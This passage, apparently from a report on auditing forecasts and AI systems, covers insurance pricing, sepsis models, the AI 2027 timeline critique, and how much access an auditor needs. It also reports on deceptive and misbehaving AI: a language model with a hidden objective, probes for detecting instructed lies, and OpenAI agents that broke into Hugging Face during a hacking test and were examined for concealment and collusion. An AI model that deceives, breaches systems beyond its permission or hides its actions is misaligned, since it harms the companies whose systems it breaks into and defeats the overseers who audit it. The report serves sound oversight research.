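The harder dispute is about factors that do predict risk. The Consumer Federation of America reported that most insurers use factors such as education and occupation to set prices, and that most consumers think this unfair. Insurers answered that such factors are highly correlated with risk, according to the federation's *Insurer Criticism of Recent CFA Report on Auto Insurance Rates* (2012). Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021), on Colorado's law, backed a ban on practices that treat customers differently by race even indirectly. Such a ban could reach very far, even to prices that reflect risk. In Missouri, the location-based part of the price was nearly twice as high in the areas with the largest minority share as in those with the smallest.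 The Missouri Department of Insurance found this justified by risk, and concluded that any method based only on geographic risk would produce areas that differ sharply by race.

An auditor cannot use loss ratios to decide between these views, because that test already assumes the actuarial one. Suppose drivers in one occupation cost an insurer $700 each in claims, drivers in another cost $900, and there are equally many of each. An insurer that pays out 80% of premiums in claims would charge them $875 and $1,125. If the law bars insurers from using occupation to set prices, and nothing else in the data reveals it, the insurer would charge everyone $1,000. The loss ratios would then be 70% and 90%, and an auditor using the actuarial standard would report that the insurer overcharges the cheaper group, even though it is only obeying the law.

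An auditor with individual records can still narrow the dispute by testing whether occupation predicts claims once the model includes mileage and driving record. If it does not, the insurer has no actuarial reason to keep it. If it does, the auditor can report how much each group's premium would change without it, which in this example is $125. Legislators would then have to decide whether drivers in the cheaper occupation should pay that much more so that the others can pay less.

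## Whether the assumptions in forecasting models can be audited

An insurance price depends on a forecast of claim costs, and the insurer learns within a year or two roughly how good that forecast was. Other forecasts take much longer to check, and people act on them in the meantime. For example, a government may cut taxes because it expects the economy to grow. An auditor who wants to prevent a mistake has to judge the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

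Financial auditors routinely test forecasting assumptions, because company accounts are full of estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US public companies, and its standard *AS 2501* gives three ways to test an estimate. The auditor can examine how the company arrived at its figure, compare it with an independent figure the auditor produces, or look at what has happened since the date of the accounts. The international standard, IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, allows the same three.

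Suppose the invented lender closes its accounts on 31 December, just after making its 1,380 loans, and forecasts that 90 will go bad. In fact 120 will, but nobody can know that when the auditor reports in March. If she examines the lender's method, she may find that its default rate came from three years of unusually low unemployment. That gives her a reason to doubt the forecast of 90, but it doesn't give her a better number.

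An auditor might use other lenders' records to make her own forecast, get a range of 110 to 140 defaults, and ask the lender to explain why it forecast 90. But if those records come from the same three good years as the lender's, her figure will probably be close to 90 and she will approve the mistake. By March she can also count actual defaults. If the lender's forecast implied 15 by then and 25 borrowers have defaulted, chance is an unlikely explanation and the forecast of 90 is probably too low. Actual defaults are the best of the three kinds of evidence, but for a ten-year forecast, almost none have been recorded when people need the audit.

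A forecast can also be reasonable and still turn out wrong. An earlier version of *ISA 540* states that a gap between an estimate and the outcome does not necessarily mean the accounts were misstated. For example, a forecast of 120 defaults made in December is still fair if a factory closes in February and 160 borrowers default.

Auditors look at the pattern of a company's choices as well as individual figures. The IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* tells them to consider whether the choice of methods, assumptions and data suggests management bias. If honest errors are as likely to lower profits as to raise them, ten independent errors would all raise profits only about one time in a thousand. Auditors can be biased too. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that they may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Auditors could reduce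 this risk by making their own forecasts before looking at the company's.

### What half a point of growth is worth

Sensitivity analysis can show how far a lender's unrecorded outcomes might move a measured gap, and it also works on forecasts. Suppose a finance ministry assumes that an economy now worth £1,000 billion will grow by 2.0% a year after inflation. In ten years it would be worth 1,000 × 1.02¹⁰, or £1,219 billion. At 2.5% a year it would be worth £1,280 billion, 5% more.

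The effect on the budget is proportionally much larger. If taxes raise 40% of national income and the ministry plans to spend £488 billion in the tenth year, the budget balances at 2.0% growth. At 2.5% it has a surplus of £24 billion, which a minister could promise to voters as a tax cut.

An auditor can do this calculation in minutes, but finding out which growth rate is right is much harder. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and each year is independent of the last, a ten-year average has a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, which is more than the half-point in dispute. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take 64 years of data, and the oldest of that data may be a poor basis for forecasting the next ten years.

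### The UK Treasury's audited assumptions

In 1997 the UK government began asking the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, to examine assumptions behind its budget projections. Hansard's *National Audit Office Staffing*, part of the official record of Parliament, says that about twelve staff contributed significantly to the first report, which the office had less than three weeks to prepare. The National Audit Office's *Audit of Assumptions for the Pre-Budget Report* (1997) followed that November.

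The Treasury had to invite an audit only when it changed a key assumption. According to Hansard (1998), the auditors did not examine the assumptions for that autumn's Pre-Budget Report because they were the same as in March. This rule was a weakness because an assumption can become wrong without anyone changing it. In 2000 the Chancellor added a "rolling review", under which the auditors re-examined each assumption three years after its last audit. According to Hansard (2003), they tested whether the assumption had led to "reasonable and cautious" projections.

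An auditor can more easily show that an assumption is cautious than that it is true. If the Treasury assumes 2.0% growth, the auditor only has to establish that growth is unlikely to be lower, not whether it will be 2.3% or 2.8%. But approving each assumption does not make the whole projection cautious, because it also depends on things that nobody listed as assumptions, such as banks continuing to lend.

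The National Audit Office was still doing this work in March 2008, when it published *Audit of Assumptions for Budget 2008*. The financial crisis deepened that autumn, and government borrowing rose to a peacetime record. This suggests that cautious, audited assumptions offered little protection against an event they did not cover. It does not prove that the auditors had approved unreasonable assumptions, since few forecasters expected a crisis of that size.

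In 2010 a new UK government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to provide independent analysis of the public finances. Previously, the Treasury made the forecast and auditors checked some of the assumptions, but Treasury ministers had a political interest in the result. The OBR makes the forecast itself. Accountancy Age's *NAO approves new government financial forecasts* reports that the National Audit Office, in its last report on forecast assumptions, found that the OBR's key assumptions "have been independently arrived at". An independent forecaster can still choose poor assumptions, so this finding does not show that the OBR's were sound.

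After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the auditors also examined the Treasury's earlier warnings about the economic effects of a vote to leave. *Key assumptions in Treasury's Brexit warnings proved untrue, say auditors* (Johnstone, 2017) reports that one assumption was no policy response to such a vote. The Bank of England cut interest rates within weeks of the vote. Because that assumption did not hold, the outcome could not show whether the rest of the Treasury's model was right.

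### A sepsis model and its definition of sepsis

Hospital software makes predictions that come true or fail within days, so an auditor can compare thousands of them with what happened. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which sells a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

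In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

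The two figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. He objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not useful to patients, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

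Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ward staff, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A low threshold could explain the number of false alarms but not the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The figure of 183 comes from the study itself, and finding those patients would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient.

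In a later study at the same hospitals, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing mattered by calculating the AUC three times for the same model and the same 77,582 stays. It was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from an alert, and when the researchers also excluded predictions from after the first sign of treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the fall may be because the model has less information early in a stay.

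Epic released a second version in 2022, using a newer international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. The Michigan study probably did not prompt it, because Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis.

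These results may overstate the new version's performance for two reasons. First, on Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Second, staff could see the alerts, which may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers used those orders to help identify Sepsis-3, so an alert could have helped cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case, making the prediction appear correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

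Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from staff. They also tested the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Version | What the test counted | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Epic's own definition | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | All predictions until discharge (Kamran and colleagues) | 0.87 |
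| First | Predictions before the patient met the criteria (Kamran and colleagues) | 0.62 |
| First | Predictions before any sign of treatment (Kamran and colleagues) | 0.47 |
| Second | Sepsis-3, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Public health surveillance definition (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.85 |
| Second | Sepsis-3 (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 |
| Second | Definition based on a Medicare quality measure (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.94 |

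Even with every patient's outcome on file, a hospital must decide what it wants to predict before it can judge how good the model is. The one decision the audits clearly helped with was whether to replace the first version with the second, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### The growth curve behind AI 2027

Auditors cannot yet compare forecasts about future AI with outcomes in this way. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting documents is a model that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code line by line and published *A deep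 critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The model starts from a measurement by the evaluation group METR called the time horizon. An AI has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The forecasters started at 15 minutes, assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for the AI to count as a superhuman coder. One forecaster put that threshold at 1.5 months of work and another, Eli Lifland, at 10 years.

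They gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, the first *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total stays below 45 months for any *n*, so the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite in under four years. The table compares this curve with one that has a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, counting a month of work as 167 hours. The table leaves out the forecasters' further assumption, which they applied to both curves, that AI will speed up AI research.

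| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row shows a test that a Reddit user ran on the full simulation and titotal took up. Replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds makes the starting AI 60 billion times worse. This delays the superhuman coder by over 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 15 months if it shrinks. The result depends much more on the shape of the curve than on what AI can do today, yet the forecasters had entered the 10% as a fixed number with no uncertainty around it.

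titotal also checked whether METR's data supported that shape. With only 11 data points, two different curves fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of the six.

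Nobody could yet check the forecast against outcomes, but titotal could apply part of its model to past years. The equation for how AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The code also differed from what a reader of the write-up might expect. For the forecasters' preferred version of the model, the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a set of research engineering tasks to predict when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had estimated personally. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables.

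Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They also dropped one argument for the shrinking curve and promised to explain that even their "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially once AI began speeding up research.

But they defended the shrinking curve itself. Lifland argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He also thought estimating an important factor by judgment was better than leaving it out for lack of data, and considered the model the "least bad" available. Without the shrinking curve, he said, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%. With the curve, an updated version of the model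 gave 25% to 40%.

The critique showed that the evidence for the central assumption, that doublings will keep getting faster, was thin, but not that the assumption was false. It was most conclusive about the code, where anyone could check who was right. Publishing the code also let readers substitute their own assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, which defends using such models, had already set the probability of the shrinking curve to about zero.

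The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its measurements. A later update in 2026 moved the dates slightly earlier again.

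What happens by the end of 2027 will not settle the argument, because the forecasts are probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of superhuman coders by then and another gives 10%. If superhuman coders arrive by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by three to one, and if they don't, it favours the second by only nine to seven. An auditor would need a record of many such predictions to judge either forecaster well.

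### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks have long records of predictions. In April 2026, US supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle that independent reviewers should be able to get a model changed, which the supervisors call "effective challenge".

Reviewers may check a model's design and past predictions and compare it with other models, much as financial auditors do with estimates. The guidance also warns about models that share assumptions. If a bank uses one unemployment forecast to approve loans, set prices and decide how much money to hold in reserve, an error in that forecast will affect all three.

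Banks that buy a model may not get its code or data, much like the hospitals that use Epic's software, but under the guidance they should still understand its design and check its results. The guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the supervisors plan to ask for information about these systems separately.

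A reviewer with full access to a bank's model can usually show that a forecast depends on an assumption long before anyone can show whether the assumption is true. Suppose the invented lender corrects its forecast to 120 bad loans if unemployment stays at 5%, plus 20 for each extra percentage point. The reviewer can confirm that the model behaves this way by rerunning it, and she can check the figure of 20 against past recessions if the lender's records go back far enough. She can't determine from the records what unemployment will be next year. But she can report that the forecast rises to 180 if unemployment reaches 8%, and the lender can then decide whether to hold enough in reserve to cover that many bad loans.

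## How much access, data and time an audit needs

An outside auditor of an AI system usually has to negotiate for any access beyond sending inputs and reading outputs, whereas a bank gives its reviewer the forecasting model to rerun. Companies resist because deeper access can expose trade secrets and customers' personal data. How much access an auditor needs depends on what she is trying to find out.

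### The case for querying and the case against it

Cen and Alur argue in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that querying the model is often enough. The auditor doesn't need the company's code or data, and she can run the same test again after the company retrains or replaces the model. She also tests the finished product, as in a car crash test. Training data and methods are weaker evidence of behaviour, because developers can build very different models from the same data or by the same method.

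Those materials can still reveal things that outputs don't. Facebook's system once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when inferring what users wanted to see. This spread emotional posts, which Facebook had not intended. An auditor who had seen that number could have asked the company to justify it. Cen and Alur accept that querying a system cannot show what its developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice.

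Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur summarise five of their objections:

- The auditor struggles to form a general picture of how the system behaves.
- She cannot study its components separately.
- A test that is too simple can mislead her.
- Methods for explaining a model from its outputs alone are limited.
- When she finds a fault, she cannot suggest how to fix it.

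One experiment supports giving auditors more than query access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a contest to find an objective hidden in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The comparison can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

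Cen and Alur agree with the other side that deeper access allows a deeper audit. But many legal requirements, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates, concern only what a system does, so an auditor can test them by querying the system. Querying may miss a hidden objective, because the objective might never affect the answers the auditor requests.

### How many queries are enough

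Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system selects one group more often than another. The number of cases she needs from each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *d* is the gap between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For a 5-point gap near a selection rate of 50%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 cases per group. The invented lender's 14-point gap would take only about 170, and a 1-point gap about 39,000.

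With too few cases, an auditor is likely to miss a real gap. If she tested 400 people from each group, she would miss a 5-point gap in selection rates about seven times in ten. Even if the two rates came out identical, the true gap could be up to about 7 points in either direction. Reporting that range would be more informative than reporting "no evidence of bias", though both would be accurate.

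The legal burden of proof determines who benefits from a small sample. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can start by presuming either compliance or non-compliance. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 points, and an auditor tests 400 people per group and finds no gap. If the law presumes compliance, the company would pass, so it has little reason to let the auditor test more people. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company would fail because the auditor has not ruled out a gap larger than 5 points, and it would then want to provide more data.

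An auditor who can choose her inputs needs far fewer cases to find direct discrimination, because she can send each application twice and change only the applicant's group. If changing the group to B turns approval into refusal for 5% of applicants and never does the reverse, about 160 pairs would give her the same 80% chance of detecting the discrimination. However, paired tests miss bias that works through income, postcode or another stand-in for the group.

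Other audits look for rare faults, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. If 3,000 random queries produce no fault, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because a system with that fault rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day could give 10,000 faulty answers daily. To rule out a fault rate above 1 in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3 million queries without a fault.

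Both calculations assume that the auditor draws her cases at random from everything the system will face. If she tests a chatbot only in English, she won't learn how it answers in Welsh, however many queries she runs. Even a random sample can contain too few of the cases that matter. Suppose 1 query in 1,000 is in Welsh and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. A random sample of 3,000 would include about three Welsh queries, and the auditor would have a 74% chance of seeing no errors in Welsh. If she instead wrote 30 queries in Welsh, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

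But the auditor would first have to think of testing in Welsh. She could get the idea from complaints, usage logs or the company's own test results, so a few internal documents might be more useful than thousands of extra queries.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for human auditors. Each probe received the information an auditor would have and learned from labelled examples to reach a verdict. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which represented computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

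The probe first had access only to the model's answer, then also to the numerical score behind it or, for language models, a summary of the word probabilities. It next gained access to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with those closest to the output. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Result from answers alone | What helped most |
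| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Fairly accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Data and computing power |
| Check whether reported answers were real | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUC 0.50 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | AUC 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | Access to one hidden layer |

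For the fairness gap, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. The finding probably holds for real systems too, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. It would not extend to the lender's true positive rate, because no hidden layer contains the missing repayment records.

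An audited company may misreport its system's answers. In the second task, a probe given only the reported predictions did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) at detecting this, however many queries it used. A bare yes or no could be a real answer to almost any query, so spotting a false one would have required prior knowledge of the model. Adding the numerical score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. The resulting average was still only about 0.69, although it includes audits with very little data. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved detection little.

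The lie-detection task used models from Mistral (24 billion parameters), Google (27 billion), Meta (70 billion) and Alibaba (72 billion). Users asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

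Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could partly make up for missing access. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could therefore offer an auditor far more data instead. Goyal and colleagues want regulators to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

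The probes did much worse on lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the AUC averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. The probes were no better than guessing for the Llama and Mistral models (0.49 and 0.47) in one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and in some cases so did more access. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who tested a probe only on familiar lies would greatly overestimate how well it detects new ones.

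Regulations should not adopt these exact numbers. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from invented data, so they were much simpler than a real hiring or lending model. The probes also learned from over 1,000 similar models whose true fairness gaps or real answers the researchers already knew, and a real auditor has no such collection. Goyal and colleagues note that another audit method might do better with the same resources. Even among the four language models, the benefit of full access over the reply text ranged from 0.08 to 0.21. The broader finding that the most useful resource depends on the question is more secure.

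### What contracts and laws allow

Auditors rarely choose how much access, data and time they get. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators should be able to send open-ended queries, have enough computing power to follow up what they find and enough time to be thorough, and be free to choose their methods and how they present their results. The paper also examines 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partially independent. For example, a company that donates queries can stop before the auditor has tested its next model.

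Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, in negotiations with outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although both had recently promised them editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators working inside a company might take secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. A person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

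The companies described their terms differently. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

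Even when an auditor can't publish a finding, she can publish the conditions she worked under. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose how they worked, what they found, what access they had and what terms they agreed to. Readers could then tell whether a finding of "no serious faults" came from a week of queries or from months inside the company.

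Auditors without a contract take legal risks instead. Christian Sandvig warned that automated queries and fake accounts might break US computer crime law, and he later challenged that law in court with other researchers. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, and Adan and colleagues note that such risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour" for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for good-faith research, provided auditors follow established good practice.

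Laws that require audits may also limit access. California's privacy law, for example, states that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to divulge trade secrets. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access. It requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and, as Cen and Alur note, grants some researchers special access to data and systems. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU. That right could help someone study a social media feed, but not a bank's lending model or an employer's hiring software.

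### Models that change during the audit

An auditor may also run out of time because the system changes. Suppose the invented lender's 2,000 applicants arrive over one month. An auditor who can't send queries has to watch real decisions, and she would need almost seven weeks to observe 1,570 people from each group. If the lender updated its model every month, she would never collect enough decisions from a single version. With query access, she could finish in an afternoon and repeat the test after each update.

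Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Automated tests would monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's answers, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. Auditors would review things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, only occasionally but in more depth.

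### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. According to Goyal and colleagues, there was only one outside investigation. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

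METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

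The agreement excluded from the investigation how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a broader pattern, so they could describe what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI was likely to prevent it from happening again.

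The investigation was originally planned to take two days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, the company invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether the larger set was complete, they tried to trace 100 random messages between agents to their transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR reports that both return visits substantially deepened the investigators' understanding and led them to revise their report. The investigation would have been much weaker if it had stopped after two days, and only OpenAI could extend it.

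The investigators had plenty of computing power and estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. But they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not collect it directly from the company's systems.

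The investigators also had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR cannot rule out that they gave deliberately misleading accounts. More data therefore helped only as far as the investigators could check the agents' analysis.

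OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the investigation's general scope and terms. METR states that, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but that is still better than not knowing whether anything important is missing.

### What a cryptographic proof can verify

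Cryptography can avoid part of the dispute over access by letting a company prove some facts about a model without revealing it. Goyal and colleagues cite two proposals for "trustless" audits, in which nobody has to take the company's word for the calculations.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the company cannot in practice find a different model that matches it. When the auditor sends a query, the company returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof. This file lets her check that the committed model gives that answer to that query, without learning anything else about the weights.

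In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the probe could not distinguish real reported answers from fake ones using predictions alone. A valid proof would show that the answers were real and all came from the same model, without requiring access to hidden layers. The auditor would still need about 1,570 cases per group to detect a 5-point gap.

A company can also prove a statistic about its model. The invented lender could commit to its model and to a set of applications, then prove that the model approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B in that set, without showing the auditor the model's weights or anyone's finances.

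To extend this to the model in everyday use, the lender would also have to send proofs to its customers, because proofs sent only to the auditor don't show which model decides real applications. If every refusal comes with a proof, an applicant or a consumer group can check that the model that made the decision is the one the auditor tested. When the lender updates its model, it has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see that the old audit no longer covers the system.

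A proof covers only the calculation. If a clerk enters the wrong income, the lender can correctly prove that the model refused someone with that income. If the lender leaves mortgages out of the committed applications, it can prove a good impact ratio even though the ratio for mortgages is much worse. To catch either problem, someone has to compare the data with payslips or the lender's full records. A proof also can't supply the repayment records of people the lender refused.

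Producing a proof also takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is easier to apply to a lender's small scoring model than to a large chatbot. For a chatbot, an auditor would probably have to settle for proofs of a sample of its answers.

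## Whether an auditor can be impartial when the audited company pays

An auditor with all the access and computing power she wants may still favour the company that hired her. In most commercial AI audits, as in financial ones, the company picks the auditor, agrees on the scope with her and pays her fee. She may be impartial, but she is not fully independent, because a verdict the company likes may bring her more work.

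### How an honest verdict can bend

Suppose the invented lender asks five auditors how they would test it for bias. Each proposes a method they sincerely believe in, and each method has an independent, even chance of producing a pass. If the lender can guess the results in advance, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding an auditor who will pass it, without anyone having to lie.

Companies can have the same effect on a whole market without foresight. Imagine 100 companies, half with strict auditors who fail 40% of their clients each year and half with lenient ones who fail 10%. Companies that pass keep their auditor, and those that fail switch to a strict or lenient one at random. Eventually, the lenient auditors have 80 of the clients. The yearly failure rate drops from 25% to 16%, although the auditors' standards haven't changed and the companies haven't improved.

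The choice of what to audit and what to publish can also mislead readers. The lender could hire an auditor to calculate one impact ratio for all its loans, without a separate ratio for mortgages. If its contract also lets it keep the report private, it can publish a pass and withhold a failure. If ten lenders did this and four failed, the public would see only the six passing audits.

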